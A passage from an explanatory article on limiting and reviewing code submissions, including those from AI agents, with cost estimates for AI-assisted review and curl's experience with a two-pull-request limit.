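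One rule can also reduce the work another requires. If a fixed format lets a program confirm the 36,000 renamed lines, the size limit applies only to the other 4,000, which would fill ten submissions and take about 11 hours to read. An AI reviewer could check each submission first. Shen and colleagues paid about nine cents per review with Claude Opus 5.5, so ten reviews might cost about a dollar, though the AI would miss too much to replace the human reviewer.

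Companies don't need to apply every rule everywhere. An experimental program with no real customer data may need no size limit. GitHub lets projects exempt trusted contributors, and a company could do the same for agents with a good record, as long as the exemption doesn't cover high-stakes actions.

Curl's experience suggests that a limit needn't drive contributors away. About six weeks after the project cut its limit to two open pull requests, Stenberg reported on 5 December that it was merging fixes at a high rate and had a record number of new contributors for the year. That count includes the months before the lower limit, so the limit's effect can't be determined from it. The maintainers still approve every contribution by hand, with help from AI reviewers. They also postponed a new batch of 25 minor findings until after their next release.
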